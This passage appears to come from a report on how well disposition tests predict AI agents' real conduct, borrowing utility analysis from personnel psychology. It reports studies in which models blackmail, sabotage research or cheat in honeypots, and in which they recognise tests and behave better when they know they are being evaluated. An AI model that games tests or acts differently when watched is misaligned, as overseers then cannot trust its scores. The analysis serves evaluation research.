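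The AI studies described so far are too few and too varied to show whether designers get better results than outsiders. Other teams with access to the models can repeat most of them, which helps protect against bias. But only Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with records of real use, and those records belong to their employer, OpenAI.

OpenAI designed the forecasting method, trained the models, supplied the graders and holds the conversation data. It benefits both from accurate forecasts and from low rates of misbehaviour, and these interests can conflict.

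A lenient grader would serve the second interest without harming the first. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools, the true forecast would be 396 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 198, and the true outcome would be 414 instead of 207. The forecast would still look exactly as accurate as it does now.

Outsiders can't check for this, because OpenAI published only aggregate rates. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and all use through OpenAI's programming interface, so it provides little evidence about the agents that other companies build on these models.

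### Preregistration

When the team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry, it also fixed the measurement period (from 7 to 21 days after release), the scoring rule, the statistical tests and three hypotheses:

- The simulation predicts rates better than assuming no change since the previous model.
- It predicts them better than the Challenging Prompts evaluations.
- No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

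Preregistration makes it hard to try several measures and report only the best, and it makes a failure visible. Williams and colleagues report that their results did not support the first hypothesis.

Preregistration can't control what a paper emphasises. The opening figure shows behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation did well, but the registered tests covered every category for which the methods could be compared. Readers can see this difference only because the plan is public.

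The table shows the p-values for the first two hypotheses at each stage. A low value means that a result this favourable would be unlikely if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Version of the analysis | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
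| Corrected after the team saw outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were fully predictive, and they supported neither hypothesis at the usual 0.05 threshold. The April figures were too favourable because the Challenging Prompts estimates were miscalculated and GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts was copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The copying error made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

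Lilienfeld and Jones warn that researchers tend to look for errors only when a result disappoints them. Williams and colleagues corrected two errors that had favoured their own method, which is reassuring. They also accept that the final figure of 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Forecasts made without seeing the outcomes

The team says none of its members looked at GPT-5.4's results until April 21, the day after the team registered the revised forecasts. If so, nobody could have adjusted the simulation to fit those results. Waiting to look at the results is a good substitute for forecasting before release, though a model's developers can learn about its behavior in other ways.

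The registry shows when the team filed its forecasts, but not what anyone had already seen. The measurement period ended on March 26, so OpenAI held the conversations for almost four weeks before the team examined them. If an outside body held the data until the forecasts were final, readers would not have to take the company's word about who had seen it.

Blinding also covered only one release, GPT-5.4. The simulation outperformed Challenging Prompts on 13 large changes in harmful content. Four of these involved GPT-5.4, and the other nine came from retrospective forecasts, for which the team could already have known the answers.

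### A version that outsiders can run

Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. Because WildChat is public, an outside group could do the same and compare models from several companies. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. WildChat also predates the wide use of agents with many tools, so the method would need separate validation for agents.

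This version protects against a developer that runs a simulation carelessly or withholds an unwelcome forecast. Outsiders can reproduce the predictor, but they can't check whether the forecasts come true, because the criterion data are still in OpenAI's logs. The error figures above also come from OpenAI.

The missing safeguard is an outside grader with access to a random sample of those logs. Audit laws might provide this access, depending on what they let auditors see. Lilienfeld and Jones recommend collaborations between researchers with opposing allegiances, who agree beforehand on what result would count against the test. For AI, such a team could include the developer and a critic of its method, both grading the same conversations.

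The bargaining study needs a similar division of labour. The company that sells the test can run the games, but someone else should grade the logs without knowing the agents' scores. The sellers of the agents shouldn't choose which deployments to include. The tester should register the list of participating companies at the start, so that no one can drop a company from the results because the test failed there.

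## What a modest validity coefficient is worth in a decision

Even a careful study by outsiders will probably find that a disposition test has a validity of 0.30 or less. Such a test can be worth millions of dollars to one user and nothing to another, depending on how many candidates there are, how much they differ and what a mistake costs. Personnel psychologists calculate this value using a method called utility analysis.

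### Why squaring the coefficient misleads

Mischel and later critics dismissed correlations of 0.30 because they explain only 9% of the variance. The arithmetic is correct, but variance is in squared units, and employers measure outcomes in ordinary units such as dollars or ratings. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, illustrate the problem with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.45 with the winnings and the dime's correlates 0.89. This two-to-one ratio matches the coins' values, but squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80% of the variance, a ratio of four to one.

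The benefit of choosing people by a test is also proportional to the unsquared correlation. With the same applicants and vacancies, a test with a validity of 0.30 gives an employer 30% of the improvement that perfect foresight would.

Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) proposed squaring observed validities and multiplying by four, arguing that only about a quarter of the variance in performance ratings reflects the person rated. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, replied that a validity of 0.60 would then explain 144% of that quarter. They added that squaring makes a test with twice the validity look four times as good.

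A popular way to show the size of a correlation can overstate it. Funder and Ozer describe a display in which a correlation of 0.30 means that 65 of 100 treated patients recover, compared with 35 of 100 untreated ones. Those figures are correct when both variables are yes-or-no and split evenly. When test scores and performance both follow bell curves, the same correlation means that about 60% of people in the top half on the test will be in the top half on performance, compared with 40% of the rest.

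### The Taylor-Russell method

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for employers who divide staff into successes and failures. The employer looks up the test's validity, the base rate (here the share of all applicants who would succeed) and the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired). The table gives the share of those hired who will succeed:

success rate = P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

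X is the test score and Y is later performance, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Applicants are hired if X reaches the cut-off x, and they succeed if Y reaches the cut-off y. The method assumes that X and Y have a bivariate normal distribution, in which each follows a bell curve and the two have a straight-line relationship.

Suppose a firm hires the top 20% of applicants, half of all applicants would succeed, and the validity is 0.30. Then x is 0.84 and y is 0. The probability that an applicant is above both cut-offs is

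∫ φ(t) × Φ(0.30t / √(1 − 0.30²)) dt, from t = 0.84 upward, = 0.134

Here φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at score t, and the Φ term is the chance that someone with that score succeeds. Dividing 0.134 by 0.20 gives 0.67, so 67 of every 100 people hired will succeed, compared with 50 if the firm hired at random.

The same test is worth much less to a firm that has to hire 80% of its applicants, because the success rate among those it hires rises only to 54%. If 90% of applicants would succeed anyway, hiring the top 20% raises the success rate only to 96%, but this cuts the failure rate from 10% to 4%.

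An employer can also start with a target success rate and calculate the validity needed to reach it. In the first example, a 70% success rate would require a validity of 0.36, according to *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility.

### The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula

The Taylor-Russell method treats a barely adequate employee and an outstanding one as equally successful. Hubert Brogden avoided this in 1949 by putting performance in money, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later added the cost of testing:

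gain = N × T × r × SDy × z − C

- N is the number of people hired.
- T is the average number of years they stay.
- r is the validity coefficient.
- SDy is the standard deviation, among employees, of the yearly money value of their work.
- z is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.
- C is the total cost of testing, including the applicants who are turned away.

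The gain is relative to hiring at random. The formula assumes that the firm hires from the top of the list down and that everyone offered a job accepts. Cabrera and Raju note in *Utility Analysis* that the best applicants sometimes decline, which lowers z.

personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility* gives an example in which a firm hires the top 100 of 500 applicants for three years. The test has a validity of 0.35 and costs $75,000, and SDy is $50,000. For the top 20%, z is 1.40.

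100 × 3 × 0.35 × $50,000 × 1.40 − $75,000 = about $7.3 million

Few firms hire at random, however. If the firm's existing method has a validity of 0.20, the new test adds only 0.15, and the gain falls by 58% to $3.1 million. personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature* extends a similar example to five years. The simple formula gives a gain of $12.2 million. This falls to $2.2 million when the calculation compares the test with the existing method, uses a broader measure of performance, and allows for tax and the lower value of future income.

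In the best-known estimate, from 1979, Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and two colleagues calculated what the US government would gain by using an aptitude test to hire programmers. They assumed 618 hires a year who stayed 9.69 years on average, an SDy (the standard deviation of yearly job performance in dollars) of $10,413 and a validity of 0.76. They estimated that one year's hires would be worth an extra $16.6 million if the government took 80% of applicants and $97.8 million if it took 5%. But the 0.76 included corrections for range restriction and an unreliable criterion, and the estimate compared the test with random hiring. A validity of 0.30 would reduce the $16.6 million to $6.5 million.

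### Is the money value guesswork?

SDy is the hardest number to estimate. Schmidt and Hunter's team asked supervisors for the yearly value of the work of an average programmer and of programmers at the 15th and 85th percentiles. On a bell curve, those percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the average, so the difference in value between either one and the average is an estimate of SDy. Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile, and that some could not or would not distinguish an average employee from one at the 85th percentile.

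A common shortcut is to set SDy at 40% of average salary. According to personnelSelectionUtility, supervisors' estimates tend to be about 1.8 times as high, which raises the estimated gain by the same factor. SDy can also be uncertain when it is calculated from real sales figures. In a 1998 study of German sales agents, including four outliers raised SDy by 49%.

This is a serious objection to quoting a gain of $7.3 million, but a weaker one to using the test. In the hiring example, the test pays for itself if SDy is more than about $510, or about $1,190 when the comparison is with the existing method. Good and bad employees clearly differ by more than that, even without an accurate estimate of SDy. The guesswork matters more when a test is expensive or when good work in the job is worth little more than poor work.

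Adding up such gains across a whole economy is much harder to defend, because employers compete for the same workers and one firm's gain from a better hire can be another firm's loss. Hunter estimated that the best use of one ability test by the US Employment Service would have been worth $79.36 billion to employers in 1980. *Evaluation of Economic Claims* says this figure was widely quoted in promotional literature for the test.

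Large figures may not persuade managers anyway. Gary Latham and Glen Whyte found in 1994 that managers were less likely to support a new selection method after seeing an estimate of its monetary value. The same thing happened when an expert, Steven Cronshaw, explained the estimate and took questions. Cronshaw later suggested that the managers had felt pressured by a sales pitch.

The finding has not held up well. Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, failed to replicate it in two studies with 145 and 186 people. In another paper, *Utility analysis*, 185 managers were indifferent to the size of the estimated gain. It is therefore doubtful that money figures discourage managers, but there is little evidence that bigger figures persuade them. The managers' indifference seems reasonable, because the estimates can easily double.

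### Choosing one of ten AI agents

The same method applies when a company tests ten AI agents and deploys the top scorer. The highest of ten scores drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.30, the chosen agent should perform 0.30 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations better than average at work, or 0.23 standard deviations better if the validity is 0.15.

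In the hypothetical bargaining study, agents break 4% of their agreements on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The top scorer should break about 3.1% if the test's validity is 0.30, or 3.5% if it is 0.15. If the company makes 100,000 agreements a year and each breach costs $200, the test saves about $185,000 a year at a validity of 0.30 and $92,000 at 0.15. Even the weaker test is worth buying if it costs a few thousand dollars.

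These savings are relative to a random choice. A company that would otherwise pick the most capable agent should count only the savings the disposition test adds. The validity coefficient also has to hold among the ten candidates.

An employer hires many different people, whereas a company may choose one agent and run a thousand copies of it. The expected gain grows with the number of hires or copies in both cases, but the risk differs. If a firm hires the top 100 of 500 applicants on a test with a validity of 0.30, some will do worse than expected and others better. These errors largely cancel out, so the group as a whole will almost certainly be better than the average applicant. If a company picks the top scorer of ten agents on a test with the same validity, there is about a 32% chance that the agent is worse than average, and every copy will be too. At a validity of 0.15, the chance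 is 41%.

Other companies can also choose the best agent because, unlike the best programmer, it can work for all of them at once. One company's gain therefore need not be another's loss, as it may be in hiring, but a whole industry could choose the same bad agent because of one misleading test.

A trial period reduces this risk. With the figures used earlier, an agent's record over 50 real agreements would correlate about 0.58 with its underlying rate of broken agreements, well above the test's 0.30. The company should therefore use the scores to decide which two or three agents to try, then choose among them based on their trial logs.

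### When the concern is a rare, severe failure

A short trial provides almost no information about a failure that happens once in a hundred deployments. Average gain is also the wrong measure here, because an agent can keep more agreements than its competitors and still be more likely to cause a disaster. The company has to state how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each cause.

In the earlier example of 10,000 deployments, a test with an AUC of 0.70 flagged 2,026, including 46 of the 100 that would have a serious breach. The risk is 2.3% for flagged deployments and 0.7% for the rest. Suppose human review costs $10,000 per deployment and always prevents a breach. The table shows the total cost of reviews and breaches under three policies.

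| Cost of one serious breach | Review none | Review flagged | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20 million | $31 million | $100 million |
| $800,000 | $80 million | $63 million | $100 million |
| $5 million | $500 million | $290 million | $100 million |

Reviewing a deployment is worthwhile when its probability of a breach is greater than the cost of review divided by the cost of a breach. The test therefore helps only if a breach costs between about $440,000 and $1.5 million. Below that range, reviewing even the flagged deployments costs more than it saves, and above it, every deployment is worth reviewing. In the middle row, the test saves about $17 million compared with reviewing none, although its scores correlate only 0.07 with serious breaches.

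### Comparing, monitoring and declaring safe

Comparing agents requires the least accuracy because the company needs only a ranking. A validity of 0.15 is enough if the test is cheap, the company has good evidence that the true validity is above zero, and the score adds to what the company already knows.

To decide how closely to monitor an agent, a company needs to estimate absolute risk, which requires a base rate from its own logs. The estimates can be rough, provided that the risk is high enough to justify extra monitoring in the flagged group and too low to justify it in the unflagged group. An AUC of 0.70 can be enough, as in the middle row of the table. However, the test missed 54 of the 100 serious breaches, so a low-risk score may justify lighter monitoring but not ending it altogether.

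Declaring an agent safe requires a much more accurate test, because the company then removes precautions that would have caught the test's mistakes. Suppose the company will accept a 0.1% risk of a serious breach. If the agent passes a test with an AUC of 0.70, the estimated risk falls only from 1% to 0.7%. The test would need an AUC of about 0.94 to bring the risk down to 0.1% while passing 80% of harmless deployments. The median AUC for instruments that predict violence was 0.72.

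Directly observing about 3,000 independent deployments without a serious breach could support the same claim, since the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk would be about 0.1%. But 3,000 copies of one model doing similar work are not independent. If the model has a flaw that only an unusual situation exposes, all the copies could run without a breach until that situation arises and then fail together.

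## Where AI models differ from human test-takers

The estimates of what a test is worth assumed that the bargaining test has a validity of 0.15 or 0.30. Those figures come from tests of people, because hardly anyone has compared AI disposition tests with conduct in deployment. The case for borrowing them is an argument by analogy:

1. Tests of people's dispositions predict later conduct modestly. Observed correlations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and AUCs are mostly between 0.6 and 0.75.
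2. AI disposition tests resemble them. They use similar questionnaires, scenarios and tasks, and companies use the scores for similar decisions.
3. Tests that are alike in these ways reach similar accuracy.
4. AI disposition tests will therefore predict conduct about as well as the human ones.

Premise 3 is the weak step. It assumes that a model, like an applicant, is one lasting individual, and that researchers can study many unrelated cases. It also assumes that the test-taker was not trained on the test and behaves the same way when tested as at other times, and that the questions mean the same thing to models as to people. Some of these assumptions are partly false for people too, but the human coefficients already reflect the resulting loss of validity, so only the additional loss in AI models matters.

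### What counts as the test-taker

An applicant who takes an integrity test is the same person who later works at the till, but with an AI model it is less clear who or what took the test. Schulz and Scheuber point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) that a reply depends on the model's weights, the text in its context and chance. Anything held only in the context is lost in a new conversation, unless the system saves it in a memory file and reads it back.

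The same model can behave differently under another name. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The researchers suggest that under other names the model behaves less like the character its safety training shaped. This result comes from one scenario and an old model. But many companies give their agents their own names and personalities, and a test of Claude as Claude may not predict well how those agents behave.

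A product can also contain more than one set of weights. Anthropic describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that routes some requests about developing AI models to an Opus model, so a test of Fable's weights alone would miss those replies. Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. In the ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues analysed, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during deployment may explain part of this.

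People behave differently in different roles, but an employer at least hires the person who took the test. An AI model may be tested under one persona and used under another, which lowers the test's validity. A buyer should therefore test the whole agent, including its name and memory. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know which personas customers will use, so it has to test the weights under many of them.

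### Few and related cases

AI researchers have far fewer independent cases than personnel researchers do. This makes their estimates of validity less precise, though it doesn't change the true validity. For example, a correlation between two safety benchmarks appeared among seven models but disappeared among 18. Employees of one firm aren't fully independent either, but personnel researchers can add more firms.

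### Training on the test

Some applicants practise for selection tests or pay for coaching, and learn which answers earn points. A developer can go much further by training a model on thousands of cases that resemble the test.

Kutasov and colleagues deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to their tests. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training responses also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

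This honeypot training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which used different situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, improved the honeypot scores just as much and also improved the audit results. Two models can therefore have the same excellent test score but behave differently elsewhere, depending on how their developers trained them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on such honeypots, almost never commits blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training.

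The audits are tests too, and Anthropic calls audits of this kind only proxies for real-world misalignment. In one case, though, working on test scores seems to have improved behaviour in use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI added closer monitoring at the same time, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. But tests copied from real failures should be harder to pass unless behaviour in use also improves.

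Training on the test can lower its validity, by an amount that depends on whether all developers do it equally. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.30, and training adds to each model's score an amount unrelated to its conduct. If every model gains the same amount, the ranking and the validity stay the same, but forecasts of how often a model will misbehave become too low. If the gains vary as much between models as the original scores did, validity falls to 0.30 / √2 = 0.21. If every model ends up with a failure rate near 1%, a test of 100 runs can hardly distinguish them.

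Coaching does the same kind of harm to tests of people. But the results of validity studies on real applicants already reflect any coaching they had, and few applicants have probably practised on thousands of near-copies of the test.

### Faking and evaluation awareness

Every job applicant knows that an integrity test is a test, and most have a reason to look honest. The tests still predict misconduct to some extent in studies of real applicants, whose scores already reflect ordinary faking. So evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't make its scores worthless. It does more harm to tests that rely on the subject not noticing, such as most honeypots and the tests in which Hartshorne and May gave children chances to cheat.

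Newer models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

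Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2. They had separate copies of the model read each conversation and judge whether it came from a test, whether the reasoning in it mentioned being in an alignment test, and whether that reasoning considered how the model's work would be overseen or graded, which they call metagaming.

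| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot, often by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations looked like real ones because everything before the last reply was real. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

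Testers cannot safely discard the runs in which a model says it is being tested and trust the rest, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models said with a signal in their internal activity that separates tests from ordinary prompts. At least 94% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal signal hardly predicted which replies did, with rank correlations below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random signal did at least as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often express conviction that it was in a safety test, but this is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test.

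The most important question for validity is whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing the internal signal changed how often models complied with harmful requests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, even though it mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models.

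By November the effects looked larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative and chose the line from several because it seemed the most revealing. Still, the result shows how awareness of a test can distort a comparison between models. Fable 5.2 cheated less often in both conditions, but Fable 5.1's rate was less than twice as high without the line and more than seven times as high with it.

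A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes similar research at Google DeepMind, in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle to solve. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real conduct is always somewhat worse than the test suggests.

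Developers rarely publish the information needed to make a correction. Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since the changes in those transcripts could be anything from slightly more polite refusals to concealed misconduct.

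Suppose half the agents in the bargaining study recognise the games, and these agents all score one standard deviation above the average of the rest. Suppose also that the test's validity among the rest is 0.30. If both halves behave equally well at work, the validity across all agents is 0.17. If the agents that recognise the games are one standard deviation worse at work, it is −0.10, and choosing the top scorers would do harm. Faking by applicants could in theory reverse a test's validity too, but the personnel studies found positive validity on average, and nobody has comparable studies of models.

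A model can also be both trained on a test and aware that it is being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the other released model that Anthropic trained on honeypots. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it didn't report the model's full results on the blackmail tests because the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. The score alone can't show whether a low blackmail rate for this model comes from good values, practice or recognition of the test.

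Clinical psychologists have a partial remedy for a similar problem, patients who underperform on purpose. Schulz and Scheuber describe memory tests with two answer options per question. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses on 50 questions will get 15 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of 10 suggests that the patient knew the answers and avoided them. Honesty tests for models have no such chance level, so testers have to vary the cues and see whether the behaviour changes.

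### Whether the questions mean the same

A questionnaire has measurement equivalence between two groups if the same answers indicate the same level of the attribute in both. Without it, a high conscientiousness score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, checked whether a consumer survey keeps its structure when AI models answer it. The 13 items cover how useful and easy to use people find online product recommendations, and whether they intend to buy. The items grouped much as theory predicts in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Llama 2's answers did not meet one criterion.

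The method weakens this result. The models gave nearly the same answers every time, even at different randomness settings, so there was little variation to analyse. To create some variation, the researchers chose one question and its answer at random, then had the model answer the others one by one with all the earlier answers in view. The result may therefore show only that a model has learned which answers usually go together in people. The models are also old, and the study did not measure conduct, since purchase intentions are survey answers.

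Models are trained on a great deal of text about how people answer questionnaires. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given a text about a traumatic event and fell partway back after a relaxation text. The same pattern in a patient would suggest anxiety, but a model could produce it by continuing the text the way such texts usually continue. Schulz and Scheuber found that none of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines ruled out this explanation. They also cite an audit of 25 studies that gave psychological tests to language models. Most of those studies had not checked whether the tests work the same way in models as in people.

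When a questionnaire written for people doesn't measure the same thing in a language model, it is likely to be less valid. This lack of equivalence probably helps explain why models' self-reports often don't match their behaviour. It matters much less for a test validated directly on models. Human tests have the same problem across languages and cultures, but two groups of people have far more in common with each other than with a language model.

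### What testers can do with a model but not a person

Some differences should make AI tests more accurate than human ones. For example, a tester can run many identical copies of an agent and average their scores, which removes almost all of the random error. If a test has a validity of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.70, removing all the random error would raise the validity to 0.30 / √0.70 = 0.36. Employers can calculate this correction for applicants, but they can't remove the error from an individual applicant's score.

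Testers can also change a single cue and leave everything else the same, as peralice did. They need many runs, because small experiments mislead here too. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), researchers told a coding agent that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. Code quality at first seemed to fall by 25%, but in a larger rerun the drop was smaller and could have been chance. The increase in the cost of the work was more consistent.

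The most valuable advantage of testing AI models is that a company can replay the same situation many times, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. Suppose a supplier announces bankruptcy halfway through an order. The company can save the conversation at that point and have copies of a new agent continue it 200 times. If the agent breaks the agreement in ten of those runs, its estimated rate of doing so in that situation is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%.

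Replay tests must imitate tools, which is difficult, and they also have the drawback of using saved conversations that contain another model's writing. Li and Ochwang'i's team found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them, and that replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the difference. But models were hardly more suspicious of conversations from other developers' models than of those from their own developer's, so the other model's writing may not seriously distort a replay test.

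### A ceiling, a floor or neither

AI tests could have higher or lower validity coefficients than human tests. A validity well above 0.30 is plausible when a test replays ordinary work and the behaviour is common, because the tester can remove much of the noise and reproduce most of the situation. The validity of a well-known honeypot could be close to zero or even negative, because models may recognise it or have trained on something like it.

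The bargaining games fall in between. They give the agent a real choice, but the agent could easily recognise 100 short games against a scripted opponent as a test. Until someone compares the scores with logs, 0.30 is only a guess, and a company that relies on it should ask whether its decision would still make sense if the true figure were zero.

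## Professional standards and legal requirements for validity evidence

A validity coefficient of 0.30 for the bargaining test would mean little to a buyer who didn't know which agents took part, who graded the logs and what happened to deployments that ended early. Professional bodies have published detailed lists of what researchers should report in such studies. The law requires much less. Employers and courts are required only in particular circumstances to show that a test predicts conduct, and AI developers are hardly ever required to.

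### The 2014 Standards

The most widely accepted rules for validity evidence are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The *Standards* were last revised in 2014, and their first chapter, *Validity*, contains 26 numbered standards.

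The chapter avoids the term "predictive validity" and treats validity as a single concept, the degree to which all the evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A correlation with later conduct is one kind of evidence for it. The chapter therefore treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. A study showing that the bargaining games help companies choose between agents would not entitle the seller to claim that high scorers can work unsupervised. Under Standard 1.4, anyone who uses scores in a new way has to justify that use, even if they only bought the test.

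A high correlation between test scores and the criterion does not by itself justify the intended use. An employer should also ask whether the criterion is sensible, whether the test suits the full range of applicants, and whether the evidence holds across groups.

Standard 1.21 requires anyone who corrects a validity coefficient for range restriction or unreliability to report the uncorrected coefficient, the method and every statistic used in the correction. Anyone quoting the 1993 validity of 0.41 for integrity tests would also have to give the observed 0.25. Under Standard 1.18, a publisher who claims that a certain score predicts adequate performance has to show how people at each score level performed, because a correlation can't support that claim. Under Standard 1.7, a publisher who claims that coaching hardly affects scores has to document how much scores change with coaching. For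 an AI test, the equivalent would be evidence of how much scores rise when a developer trains a model on similar items.

The Standards set no minimum coefficient. Higher stakes may call for stronger evidence, but the decision that there is enough rests on professional judgment.

A new edition of the *Standards* is in preparation. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the revision committee in June 2024, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the foundations chapters for April 10, 2026. AERA and NCME scheduled another session, on major changes to the chapters about developing, scoring and documenting tests.

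### Guides for employers, risk assessors and modellers

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes a guide for personnel psychologists, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The APA approved the fifth edition in August 2018, after a three-year revision to make it consistent with the 2014 Standards. The Principles are not law, but the California State Personnel Board, writing about an earlier edition, noted that courts had deferred to them in employment cases.

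*Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies* (Singh, Yang and Mulvey, 2014) presents a 50-item checklist called RAGEE. Singh also led the 2013 study that found higher accuracy in research by the instruments' own designers.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for medical studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Boulesteix, Denniston and colleagues wrote it to promote complete, accurate and transparent reporting. It also suits the bargaining test, because a formula that turns game scores into expected rates of broken agreements is a prediction model.

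The table summarises what each guide asks authors to report.

| | Standards (2014) | SIOP Principles (2018) | RAGEE (2014) | TRIPOD+AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Composition in detail, with self-selection and dropout | How it was drawn and how it compares with applicants | Setting, recruitment and characteristics | Setting, dates and eligibility rules |
| Criterion | Relevance, reliability and likely biases | Relevance, reliability and contamination | Definition of the offence and source of records | Definition, method of assessment and any blinding |
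| Timing | Interval between measures; later changes in conditions | Predictive or concurrent design | Length of follow-up | Time horizon of the prediction |
| Missing cases | Extent and treatment | Treatment of missing data and outliers | People lost or excluded | Extent and treatment |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or confidence intervals | Significance or confidence intervals | Margins of error | Confidence intervals |
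| Calibration | Results at each score level, if the publisher claims a score is adequate | No separate item | Choice of accuracy statistics | Named among the measures of performance |
| Conflicts of interest | No item in the validity chapter | No separate item | Authors' interests and funding | Authors' interests and funding |

TRIPOD+AI is the best model to follow for a test that produces predicted rates, and it also includes an item on study registration. The Standards give better guidance on what a score means and which uses the evidence supports. All four documents are guides to disclosure, so a study could satisfy every item even if it found a validity of zero.

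### The duty to validate employment tests

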